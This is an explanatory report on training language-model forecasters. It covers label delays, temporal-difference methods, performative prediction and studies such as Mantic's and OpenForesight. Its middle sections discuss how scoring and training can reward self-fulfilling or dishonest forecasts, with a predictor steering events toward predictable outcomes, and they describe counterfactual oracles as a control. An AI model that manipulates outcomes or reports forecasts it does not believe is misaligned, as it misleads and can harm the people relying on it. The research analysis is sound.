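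A developer also has to use early signs to predict the final outcome, rather than reward the signs themselves. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared policies for targeting customers, judging them by revenue over 18 months. Optimising directly for revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat the company's existing policy. Estimates from a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from early signs, were indistinguishable from the true long-term effects once the first month had passed.

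### Market prices as labels

For some slow questions, prediction market prices provide a probability today. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, an Oxford thesis by Amit Levy, used prices from the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. Levy gave small Qwen models an AI-written summary of the news on each question and rewarded them for matching the current price. Training raised the average log score of the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, from −1.66 to −0.42 (higher is better). This score weights the two possible outcomes by the market's probabilities. Anthropic's older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored −0.62.

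This shows that the small model learned to agree with the market. Levy did not score these forecasts against the outcomes, so the result doesn't show that the model predicts events better than Claude. The larger Qwen models ended at about the same level as the smallest, which Levy attributes to the limited information in the summaries. The measure may also be part of the reason, because even a model that exactly matches the market price scores well below zero when the price is uncertain (−0.69 at a price of 50%).

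Levy chose prices because outcomes had worked badly in his experiments. In one, he took school maths problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a probability. For an answer of 40, he drew a 1 with 40% probability and a 0 otherwise, and graded the model against the draw. After 512 problems, the model's accuracy was about 65%, compared with 75% when he graded it against the true answer and about 67.5% when he rewarded only the format. In another experiment, models trained on the outcomes of real events ended up answering 50% to every question.

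These failures don't show that outcomes are too noisy to learn from. The runs were small, and Turtel and colleagues succeeded with 10,000 Polymarket outcomes. Levy also used standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation and so distorts training on random outcomes. In a note added in October 2026, he writes that this weakens his outcome-based results.

According to Lee and colleagues, whether market prices or outcomes are better labels depends on how many similar events the training data contains. Suppose a type of event happens 70% of the time and the market always prices it at 75%. The price has a squared error of 0.0025, while the average of *N* outcomes has an expected squared error of 0.21/*N*. The two errors are equal at 84 events, and the outcomes are better above that number. Elections and wars rarely provide that many comparable cases, which favours using the price. Lee and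 colleagues suggest using prices and outcomes together, and giving less weight to markets with few participants.

Prediction market prices may be least reliable at the long horizons where developers need them most. Suppose an event that is practically impossible within three years trades at 5%. Someone who bets against it pays 95 cents and gets a dollar back in three years, a return of 1.7% a year. Unless the market pays interest, a savings account may pay more, so traders have little reason to correct the price.

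### Learning from a later forecast

A forecaster usually knows more as the deadline approaches, so its later forecasts can help train its earlier ones. Lee and colleagues give the example of a rocket that must pass a test months before its flight. Suppose the rocket has a 60% chance of passing, and the flight succeeds 80% of the time if it passes the test and 20% of the time if it fails. Before the test, the right forecast for the flight is 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 20% = 56%.

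After the test, a good forecaster predicts 80% if it succeeded and 20% if it failed. Using this later forecast as the label for the original one gives the right average, 56%, with about a third of the variance of the final outcomes, and the label is available months sooner. But if the forecaster wrongly predicts 90% after a successful test, the average label rises to 62%, and training on these labels makes the original forecast too high as well.

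Sutton's temporal-difference method makes such corrections at every step. Suppose a model puts the chance of an event this year at 40% in January, 55% in May and 50% in September, and the event happens in December. The January forecast was 60 points too low, which is the sum of the later changes: +15, −5 and +50. A developer can therefore apply each change when it occurs instead of waiting for December. Sutton's rule for adjusting the weights *w* at step *t* is

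Δ*w*ₜ = α(*P*ₜ₊₁ − *P*ₜ) × Σ λᵗ⁻ᵏ∇*P*ₖ, summed over all steps *k* up to *t*

Here *P*ₜ is the forecast at step *t* (with the outcome in place of the next forecast at the end), α sets the size of the adjustment, and ∇*P*ₖ is how the forecast at step *k* responds to small changes in the weights. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back each change reaches:

| λ | Total correction to the January forecast, before scaling by α |
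|---|---|
| 1 | 15 − 5 + 50 = 60 points |
| 0.5 | 15 − 2.5 + 12.5 = 25 points |
| 0 | 15 points |

With λ at 1, the total correction is the same as in conventional training on the outcome. With λ at 0, only the May forecast corrects the January one, and a surprise in December corrects only the September one. The surprise affects early forecasts like January's indirectly, over many later questions.

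Training each forecast towards the next one, instead of towards the final outcome, can filter out luck. Suppose a model gives a company a 30% chance of surviving the year. The company then runs into a funding crisis that one company in ten survives, so the model lowers its forecast to 10%, but the company survives. Conventional training would raise the original 30% towards the actual outcome, while temporal-difference training would lower it towards 10%, which is the better update if the 10% is based on many earlier crises.

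The weakness is that a model's forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. If a model forecasts 50% on every date, it has no changes to learn from until the outcome arrives. A developer could reward a language model's early forecast for being close to a later one, but the reward must train only the early forecast. If it trained both, the model could get a higher reward by ignoring the news in between.

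Developers can also combine the method with survival analysis. In the takeover example, the chance of a takeover within 12 months is the chance of one in the first month, plus the chance of no takeover that month multiplied by the forecast for the remaining 11. A developer can therefore start training after one month, using the model's own forecasts as targets for companies that have not been taken over. *Deep End-to-End Survival Analysis with Temporal Consistency* (2024) applies this idea to large neural networks and keeps the target forecasts fixed for longer periods, because training is unstable when the targets change with every update.

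### Lessons that arrive out of date

A model trained on correct labels can still be wrong if the world has changed since the forecasts were made. Suppose a bank trains a model on two-year loans from 2024, whose outcomes are known in 2026. If living costs have risen sharply by then, new borrowers will default more often than the model predicts from their income and credit history. The bank can see immediately if its applicants have become younger or poorer, but it can't see that the same kind of applicant has become riskier until the new loans start to fail.

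Yang, Zhan and Li (2020) describe the resulting dilemma in advertising, where a company must either wait for accurate labels or train on fresh data. According to the advertising study with the Criteo data, waiting 30 days for complete labels already leaves a model badly out of date. Some lessons expire faster than others. "Large building projects usually finish late" may hold for decades, while "the central bank will raise interest rates at its next meeting" can expire within weeks.

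Language models get worse at predicting text from further in the future. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared models trained on text from different years. Because some years' text is harder to predict, it measured how much worse each model did on a year's text than a model trained on that year. The gap grew steadily with the number of years between training and test, and it was larger for later years than for earlier ones. But this test measures how well models predict the next piece of text, and that ability may decline faster than the ability to weigh evidence about events.

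Studies of trained forecasters are more encouraging. Chandak and colleagues compared results by month and found that the trained models were consistently better than the originals from May to August 2025, although only 47 questions resolved in August. In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026), Guo, Huang and colleagues trained models on American share prices up to December 2023 and tested them on decisions from May 2025 to June 2026. A forecast scored zero if it got the direction wrong and up to 100 if it got both the direction and the size of the move right. The trained models' scores fell by only two or three points between the first and last test periods. Their training covered 13 years, so it included both good and bad markets.

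### Whether short-horizon practice helps with long horizons

Most of these substitutes would be unnecessary if skill at one-day questions carried over to one-year questions. Guo and colleagues provide some evidence on this by reporting results by horizon. Their trained 30-billion-weight model scored 56.4 on horizons of 1 to 10 trading days and 52.3 on horizons of 21 to 126 trading days. Their smaller trained model scored 49.3 and 43.7 on the same two ranges.

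The trained models did only somewhat worse at horizons of up to six months. But the results don't show that short-horizon practice produced the long-horizon skill, because the training included all of these horizons and Guo and colleagues don't report how the untrained models did on each. The main test also kept only cases where the evidence at the time supported the price move that followed. On all 412 candidates from the last test period, the larger model scored 35, compared with 28 for a simple rule based on past price movements.

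The open model GLM-5.3, which had no such training, scored 57.4 on the long horizons, better than either trained model. That could mean general ability matters more than practice at long horizons. The score could also reflect leakage, because GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, after every test decision, and may have learned about some of the price moves from its training data. Its overall score was far lower in the last test period than in the first, which fits with leakage.

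A direct test would be to train one model only on questions that resolve within a week and another only on questions that take six months, then compare both on new six-month questions. With live questions, the first outcomes for training the second model would arrive after six months, and the comparison would take another six.

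## Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast with a horizon of months also gives people months to act on it. Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast that a bank has a 90% chance of suffering a run, in which many depositors withdraw their money at once. Worried readers empty their accounts, and the bank fails when it would otherwise have survived. Now suppose a doctor sees that a patient has a 30% chance of a heart attack and prescribes cholesterol-lowering drugs, and the patient stays well.

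The bank forecast helped cause the outcome it predicted, while the medical forecast helped prevent the one it predicted. A training program that ignores these effects gives the bank forecast a Brier score of 0.01, close to perfect, and the medical forecast a worse score of 0.09. Repeated training makes the problem worse. If treatment lowers such patients' risk to 10%, the program teaches the model to predict 10%, and a doctor who sees that forecast may stop prescribing the drugs.

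### Whether a published forecast can be right

Two papers from 1954 showed that it is usually possible to publish a correct forecast of human behaviour even if people react to it, which economists had doubted. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*. Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which can attract voters to the leading candidate or the trailing one, in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

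Their argument also works for probabilities. Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of an event once someone has published the forecast *p*. *f*(*p*) can't be below *p* when *p* is 0%, or above *p* when *p* is 100%. If people's reactions change gradually with the forecast, *f*(*p*) must therefore equal *p* for at least one forecast from 0% to 100%. A forecaster who publishes that number gives the correct probability, even after people react to it.

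The argument can fail when a small change in the forecast causes a large change in how people react. Suppose a regulator rescues a bank only if the published chance of failure is at least 50%. The actual chance is 10% with a rescue and 60% without one, so every forecast below 50% is too low and every other forecast is too high. The argument also doesn't help a forecaster who doesn't know how people will react.

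Research on scoring rules mostly assumed that forecasters can't influence the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that McCarthy, an early theorist of scoring, stated this assumption openly in 1956.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its current name in machine learning. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper distinguishes two goals that are the same when predictions don't affect outcomes. A *performatively stable* model is the best model for the outcomes that follow from its own use, so retraining on those outcomes leaves it unchanged. A *performatively optimal* model scores best of all possible models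 when each is scored on the outcomes its own use would produce.

### How a proper score can reward a false forecast

The two goals separate in a simple example. Suppose that

*f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p*

so the event has a 20% chance if the published forecast is 0% and an 80% chance if it is 100%. The only forecast that comes true is 50%, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A self-defeating event could instead follow *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, for which 50% is again the only correct forecast.

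| Published forecast | Self-fulfilling: true chance | Expected Brier score | Self-defeating: true chance | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 | 80% | 0.80 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 | 65% | 0.39 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 | 35% | 0.39 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 20% | 0.80 |

In the self-fulfilling case, the honest forecast has the worst expected score in the table. A forecaster normally can't reduce the part of the expected Brier score that comes from chance, but here publishing 100% makes the event more predictable, which lowers that part from 0.25 to 0.16. The forecast is then off by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04, but the total of 0.20 is still better than the honest forecast's 0.25.

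The log score reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it. A forecast of 100% risks an unlimited penalty, so the best forecast is about 84% (or, equally, 16%). Publishing a forecast of 84% gives the event a true chance of about 70%.

In the self-defeating case, a forecast of 50% scores best only because the example is symmetrical. Suppose doctors respond more strongly to higher forecasts, so that a patient's risk is 0.3 − 0.2*p* when the forecast is *p*. The correct forecast is then 25%, but a forecast of about 29% scores best and lowers the true risk to 24%. The exaggerated warning scores slightly better because it makes the patient's health more predictable.

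Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that changing the scoring rule doesn't generally solve this. They call a forecast honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it. They prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast is honest and a dishonest one scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world reacts to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest unless it is at an extreme such as 0% or 100%.

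The possible error grows with the forecaster's influence. For yes-or-no questions graded with the Brier score, their limit on the error works out to half the influence. If moving the forecast from 0% to 100% changes an event's chance by 20 points, the best-scoring forecast can be wrong by up to 10 points. They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes, and the average error was about as large as moving 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another.

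Their bank-run example has three honest forecasts. The chance of a run is

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

so a newspaper's AI can truthfully publish 10%, 60% or 90%. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, which means the score is indifferent between a probably safe bank and a probably doomed one. The best forecast of all is worse. Publishing 100% makes a run 94.6% likely and earns an expected score of 0.054. On this curve, the forecaster does best by announcing that a run is certain.

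For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can design a score that makes the highest-scoring forecast almost honest, but the score penalizes errors very unevenly. With the influence in the first example and an allowed error of one percentage point, their formula penalizes a small mistake near 67% about 150 times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%. Training on that score would do little to make a model accurate near 50%. They prove that any score that guarantees almost honest forecasts has a similar imbalance, and that no such score exists for questions with three or more outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation, but within a narrower model of how forecasts affect events.

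### What training would teach the model

These results describe the forecast that earns the best score. Whether training produces that forecast depends on where the outcomes come from and which rewards the developer compares.

In a backtest, the model can't influence the outcomes because they have already happened, but other people's forecasts may have influenced them. For example, a hospital chart may record that a patient died after doctors judged further treatment hopeless and stopped it. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that this is a problem even if the patient would have died anyway, because stopping treatment prevents anyone from learning whether the doctors were right. A model trained on such charts learns what happens to these patients under the decisions doctors made at the time.

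A live system's forecasts can influence events only if people read them and act on them. Suppose an event happens with probability *f*(*p*) = 0.2 + 0.6*p* when a model publishes the forecast *p*, and a developer retrains the model after each round on the outcomes that followed. If the model first publishes 90%, the event happens 74% of the time, and retraining moves the forecast to 74%. The event then happens 64% of the time, then 59%, then 55%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 50%, so retraining leads to the forecast that matches how often the event happens, even though some miscalibrated forecasts would score better.

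With *f*(*p*) = 0.8 − 0.6*p*, the forecasts go from 90% to 26%, 64%, 41% and 55%, alternating above and below 50% as they approach it. A stronger reaction can prevent them from settling. If the chance of the event is 1 − *p*, the forecasts alternate between 90% and 10% forever. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if the outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error has a suitable shape, and that it can fail to settle otherwise.

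A model can settle on an accurate forecast that makes a bad outcome likely. On the bank-run curve, a model that starts above 60% moves towards 90%, and one that starts below 60% moves towards 10%. Both forecasts end up accurate, but in one case the bank will probably fail.

Reinforcement learning usually adjusts the model a little at a time, and the effect of influence depends on the comparison. GRPO compares rollouts on the same question, and they all face the same outcome, because the event happens or fails to happen only once. If the published forecast gives the event a chance *f*, a rollout that says *pᵢ* has an expected Brier score of

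(*pᵢ* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*)

Publishing an extreme forecast can improve the second term, but that term is the same for every rollout on the question, so subtracting the group average removes it. The remaining term is smallest when *pᵢ* equals *f*, so training favours the rollout that best describes the event after publication, whichever rollout was published.

For example, suppose the model makes forecasts of 50%, 80% and 100%, and the developer publishes the 100%. In the self-fulfilling example, this gives the event an 80% chance. The expected scores are 0.25, 0.16 and 0.20, so the 80% forecast gets the most credit, although the 100% forecast made the event likely. If the model learns to forecast 80% and the developer publishes that, the best forecast becomes 68%. Repeating this moves the forecasts towards 50%, as in retraining.

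A published rollout has a small advantage over the others, because publishing it moves the event's true chance towards its forecast, but this doesn't change where training settles in the example. If the rollouts forecast 30%, 50% and 70%, and the developer publishes one of them at random, the average squared distance from the true chance is about 0.01 for the 50% forecast and 0.05 for each of the others. The argument also requires leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which on its own pushes forecasts towards 0% and 100%. A self-fulfilling event would partly hide the resulting error, since a wrong forecast of 100% would give the event a true chance of 80%.

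Comparing rewards across questions can give a model credit for influencing outcomes. Suppose the model publishes one forecast on each of many similar questions, 50% on half of them and 100% on the rest. The 50% forecasts earn an average reward of −0.25 and the 100% forecasts earn −0.20, so the overall average is −0.225. Relative to that average, the 100% forecasts have an advantage of +0.025 and the honest 50% forecasts have one of −0.025, so training shifts the model toward 100% forecasts. PPO, which compares each reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward, could have this effect if each forecast influences its own event.

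A developer can also reintroduce the problem after training by keeping whichever version of a model has the best live Brier score. If one version publishes 50% and another publishes 100%, the second scores better, so the developer selects the more influential forecaster even if the training method did not reward influence.

### The Predict-O-Matic

In 2019, the AI researcher Abram Demski wrote *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a short story about a machine built only to make accurate predictions. The story explores the worry that such a machine could start to shape events so that its predictions come true, even though nobody asked it to.

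John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, replied that this shouldn't happen by default. A learning program looks for patterns in its data, and even if the data mention the program, nothing in that process makes it treat itself differently from anything else. It also can't use its forecast as evidence before making it. John_Maxwell compares the program with a famous stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued, then realises that saying so will make investors sell. The analyst then has to search for a forecast that will still be true after it is published, which is an extra step that ordinary prediction doesn't include.

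In the comments, Lukas Finnveden answered that this holds for a model trained on a fixed set of past events. He argued that if a developer trains it on events that its own forecasts have affected, training selects versions that find self-fulfilling forecasts, because they make fewer mistakes. The arithmetic of group comparisons supports part of his argument. Training on live events can lead to self-fulfilling forecasts, but it favours the most predictable of them only if the developer compares rewards across different events.

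Another commenter, Vanessa Kosoy, showed that a model can drift into self-fulfilling forecasts without any concept of itself. In her example, a prediction of A comes true 99% of the time, and a prediction of B always comes true. The model assumes that its predictions have no effect, estimates how often each outcome occurs, and makes each prediction with that frequency. If it predicts each outcome half the time, B occurs 50.5% of the time. The model then raises its estimate for B and predicts B more often, until it predicts only B. The outcome is then completely predictable, although nothing in the program searches for the more predictable outcome.

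*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considers much more capable predictors. Training on past data neither rewards nor penalises a model for accounting for its own influence, because its forecasts couldn't have affected those outcomes. Its behaviour once people start to use its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalises. If it does account for its influence, accuracy alone gives it a reason to prefer stable, predictable futures, which aren't necessarily good ones, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

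Hubinger and colleagues doubt that people's refusal to bring about a future that looks bad would be enough protection, because a predictor could choose a future that looks good to its readers but isn't. People may also bring about a bad outcome by responding sensibly to a forecast of it. If a trusted model predicts that share prices will fall, each investor is better off selling, even though they would all prefer that prices didn't fall.

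So far the case rests on arguments and toy models, not on observations of a trained forecaster steering events. The models in the forecasting studies described earlier have little opportunity to influence events, because they train on past events or on forecasts that few people act on. The worry becomes more practical as people rely on the same few models for decisions about loans, investments or medical care.

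### Harm that looks like accuracy

Medicine offers the clearest examples, because hospitals already use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. But radiotherapy works better on fast-growing tumours, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

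Some invented numbers show why nobody might notice. Suppose the hospital sees 100 patients with each type of tumour. When it treated them all, 40 patients with fast-growing tumours survived six months, and so did 60 with slow-growing tumours, who would have survived that long without treatment. Under the new policy, the number of six-month survivors with fast-growing tumours falls to 20.

| | Everyone treated | Model decides |
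|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors, fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Chance of ranking a survivor above a non-survivor | 60% | 71% |
| Average Brier score of the original forecasts | 0.24 | 0.22 |

(The ranking figure counts ties as half.) Twenty more patients die, and the model's ranking and Brier score both improve. A calibration check would show a problem at first, since the model predicts 40% survival for a group in which only 20% survive. But if the hospital then retrains the model on the new outcomes, the model predicts 20%, the check no longer shows a problem, and the hospital has even more reason to withhold treatment.

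A beneficial model can look worse for the same reason. A model might distinguish patients with a 30% chance of a heart attack from those with a 10% chance. If doctors then treat the high-risk patients and lower their risk to 10%, the model's ranking becomes no better than chance. A hospital that judged the model by its current accuracy would drop it even though it was helping doctors prevent heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the setting they study, a model that is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has made no difference to outcomes, so it was useless for their decisions.

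The radiotherapy case is hypothetical, and the rest of the evidence is proofs and simulations rather than measured harm to real patients. But the simulations use ordinary treatment effects, and some harmful policies raised the ranking measure by more than 10 percentage points. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives a similar hypothetical about ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to patients with a predicted survival chance below 10%, those patients may do even worse. The hospital could also miss that the technology had improved enough to save some of them.

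In policing, feedback from a prediction can both lower and raise recorded crime. Perdomo and colleagues note that predictions of where crime will occur influence where police patrol, which may deter crime. But more officers may also record more offences, which would seem to confirm the prediction. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, warns that self-fulfilling loops can entrench bias against marginalised groups.

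### A speaker who reads the odds

Prediction markets have produced a well-documented case of a forecast changing what it predicts. On 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by listing the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." According to Bloomberg's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025), people had used Kalshi and Polymarket to bet $84,000 on which words would come up during the call. DL News reports that Armstrong said he had been "a little distracted" because he was following the market.

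A forecaster could have studied every previous Coinbase call, correctly judged that "Web3" was unlikely, and still received a terrible score. Better resolution wouldn't help, because Armstrong really did say the words and the label was right. This differs from someone heating a temperature sensor, where readings from a nearby station can show that the label is wrong.

In this case, unlike the bank run, Armstrong's remarks suggest that he responded to the existence of the bets, not to a particular probability. A forecaster therefore can't avoid the problem by keeping forecasts private, because the market has already published the question. Betting also gives a speaker or a friend of the speaker a financial reason to change the event, and saying one extra word takes almost no effort.

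Such questions already appear in tests of AI forecasters. *FutureWorld* includes a daily benchmark, separate from its yes-or-no training questions. One sample question in the benchmark is about what Google will say during its next earnings call, and the 22 options include "Banana", "CAPTCHA" and "TikTok". An executive who saw the list could make any of them correct by saying it on the call. A developer can reduce this risk by choosing events that one person can't easily change, such as national inflation rather than the wording of a speech.

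### Grading forecasts that nobody saw

The most direct remedy is to reward the model only when nobody reads its forecast. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls this design a *counterfactual oracle*, where an oracle is an AI that only answers questions. Most of the time, people read the answer and the model gets no reward. Occasionally, a random process hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer against it. The model therefore gains nothing by influencing readers, and its best strategy is to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast.

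An experiment tested the idea on 26 invented companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network, trained only on cases where the forecast was hidden, learned to predict profits almost perfectly in those cases, but its published forecasts stayed wrong. For a company that would earn 6 without a forecast, it published 6, and the company then earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The correct forecast to publish was 10.5, because the company would then have earned 10.5, but nothing in the network's training rewarded that answer.

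This apparent error is an advantage for warnings. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient wants to know the risk without treatment. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the same point about AI systems that identify future dangers, because people want to act on those predictions and make them false. The design is much less useful to someone who needs to know what will happen, such as an investor reading a profit forecast that everyone else is reading too.

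Grading only hidden forecasts also wastes most of the data. If the system hides one forecast in a hundred, a developer needs 500,000 questions to get 5,000 graded answers. And the hidden cases must be free of the forecast's influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question, the first will be predicting a world in which they read the second one's answer. Hubinger and colleagues similarly object that hiding one model's output does little if people keep reading the output of similar models. They suggest asking a model to predict a world without any powerful AI, though they are unsure how reliably anyone could make a model do so.

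Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design limits answers to a short list that people consider safe. A forecaster that outputs only a probability comes close to this. It has far less scope for manipulation than one that also writes a persuasive explanation, although in the bank example a single number was enough to cause a run.

### Measuring the influence

A developer can also measure the effect of forecasts by hiding some of them at random. Suppose a hospital shows doctors the forecasts for 1,000 high-risk patients and hides them for another 1,000. If 20% of the first group and 30% of the second have heart attacks, the forecasts prevented about 10 heart attacks per 100 patients, with a standard error of about 2. The developer can also train on the second group's outcomes, since the forecasts didn't affect them.

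Small effects take many more cases to detect. For a difference of 2 percentage points to be twice its standard error, the hospital would need about 4,100 patients in each group. Hiding a useful warning is also an ethical problem, because it leaves patients untreated. The method hardly works for a bank run, since there is only one bank and its depositors talk to each other.

Without running an experiment, a developer can give less weight to outcomes that a forecast probably influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for predictions that further treatment would be useless, but acknowledges that it leaves the model less to learn from. The developer could also make better use of cases in which doctors treated the patient despite a poor forecast, though these patients may be unusual, since the doctors had some reason to treat them.

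### Forecasts for each possible response

Another approach is to give a separate forecast for each response. For example, the model forecasts a patient's risk as 30% without the drug and 10% with it, instead of giving a single risk of 20%. The doctor then chooses, and the developer grades only the forecast for the chosen treatment. The doctor's reaction no longer makes the forecast wrong, provided the forecast affects the patient only through the choice of treatment. That condition would not hold if, for example, the forecast frightened the patient into quitting smoking.

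When a model forecasts the outcome of each option, only the forecast for the chosen option can be graded. If doctors give a drug to prevent heart attacks to everyone at high risk, no outcome can correct the model's estimate of those patients' risk without it. If they give it mainly to the sickest patients, the treated group may have more heart attacks than the untreated one, and the model may learn to predict that the drug is harmful.

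Grading only the chosen option can also reward a false forecast. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of surviving with surgery and a 10% chance without it. If a model reports both figures accurately, the doctor operates, and the model's expected Brier score is 0.25. If it instead puts survival with surgery at 5%, the doctor doesn't operate. The model's accurate forecast of 10% without surgery then earns a better expected score of 0.09, and nobody tests the false one. Oesterheld and colleagues trace this problem to earlier research on forecasts that guide decisions, and describe one proposed solution, in which the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random so that every forecast has some chance of being graded. A hospital can do that when doctors don't know which treatment is better, as in a clinical trial, but a central bank can hardly decide at random whether to rescue a bank.

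## How much forecasters improve and what carries over

Training on outcomes has helped fairly small open models match much larger general ones in several tests. Two of the most detailed studies come from outside Lightning Rod, one by the forecasting company Mantic and one by Chandak and colleagues at research institutes in Tübingen. Both report clear gains, but what the models learned is less certain.

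### Mantic's experiment

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, a guest post from March 2026, describes how Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions asking whether an event would occur before a given date. Mantic sells forecasts and Thinking Machines sells the training service Mantic used, so both gain from a good result.

In Mantic's system, research agents gather evidence and summarise it in a prompt. A predictor then describes several scenarios for when the event will next happen and gives each a weight and a spread of dates. Suppose it gives 30% weight to a scenario in which the event has a 50% chance of happening before the deadline, and 70% to one in which it has a 10% chance. The forecast is then 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 10% = 22%. Mantic ran the research once for each question, stored the result and trained only the predictor. It used GRPO without dividing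 by the standard deviation, and found training steadier with the Brier score than with the log score.

The test used questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus's *baseline score* is the log score rescaled so that always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Training raised the model's average from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. Those averages are about what a forecaster would earn by always giving the actual outcome 65% and 69%, respectively. Always forecasting an 18.8% chance of Yes, the share of Yes answers in the previous quarter's tournament, earns 22.3. The model scored well above that before training, so learning how often to expect a Yes probably explains little of the gain.

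Training added 7 points when the model had the prepared research and the scenario tools, but only 3 when it didn't. The model trained without them never scored as high as the untrained model did with them.

The training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025, so some come from after the test quarter, which weakens the test. Stored research for a question about autumn 2025 could easily mention who had won an election in May. The post says the model had not seen the test questions, but it describes no step to keep later news out of training. Such news could also help explain the difference between 7 points and 3, because only one version read the research summaries. Mantic also tracked the test score during training and reports the level at which it stopped rising, so the 45.8 may partly reflect luck.

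Mantic then searched for the best combination of five forecasts, which turned out to be two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. Removing Grok 4 hurt performance most, followed by removing the trained model, while other models could replace Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 with little loss in performance. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro make similar forecasts, so combining them helps little, whereas the trained model's forecasts tend to differ from both. Mantic doesn't mention using separate questions to choose the combination, so the exact weights may work better for this tournament than for the next.

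### OpenForesight

Chandak and colleagues trained on questions that ask for a name or a place instead of a yes or no, because a model that reasons badly still gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time, and training then reinforces the bad reasoning. A model that correctly names the next prime minister of Ukraine is much less likely to have been lucky.

Their dataset, OpenForesight, is the filtered set of 52,183 news questions described earlier. Training on raw questions had made the model worse, probably because many contained their own answers, but removing those answers provided only part of the benefit of filtering. Qwen3-8B did better after training on 10,000 questions that had passed every filter than on 30,000 that had only been edited to remove the answers. A version of the study was presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026 as *Curating the Future*.

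The reward adds one point for a right answer to a Brier-type score, on which higher is better and stating 0% confidence always earns 0. Without the extra point, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns an average of only 0.0025 when the model states 5% confidence. That is hardly better than giving up, and a model trained on the Brier-type score alone answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. The extra point raises the average for the same guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4% when it was added. Rewarding only right answers made the model's stated confidence so unreliable that it scored below zero.

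The final model, OpenForecaster-8B, also trained on 2,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The run took about 1,000 hours of computing on H100 chips, and the training questions cost about $2,200 to make. Chandak and colleagues tested the model on 302 questions from May to August 2025, drawn from five news outlets that had supplied none of the training questions:

- On the Brier-type score it beat gpt-oss-120b, which has about fifteen times as many weights.
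- In accuracy it beat Qwen3-235B but fell slightly behind some other large models.
- On 86 questions from the FutureX benchmark it had the highest accuracy by a wide margin.
- On 449 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus it beat DeepSeek-R1, but gpt-oss-120b was clearly better than every other model.

The advantage over gpt-oss-120b therefore holds for open-ended questions that a language model wrote from news articles, which resemble the training data, but disappears on yes-or-no questions that people wrote.

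### What carries over to other tasks

In a separate experiment, Chandak and colleagues tested whether training on one question format helps with another. They trained one copy of Qwen3-8B on 20,000 open-ended questions, another on 20,000 yes-or-no questions and a third on 10,000 of each. Open-ended training raised accuracy on new open-ended questions from 19.3% to 22.4% and the Brier-type score from −0.009 to 0.086. Yes-or-no training raised the Brier-type score on those questions only to 0.004. Open-ended training alone did not improve forecasts on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. The mixture helped with both formats, so a developer who wants a general forecaster apparently has to train it on every format it will need to handle.

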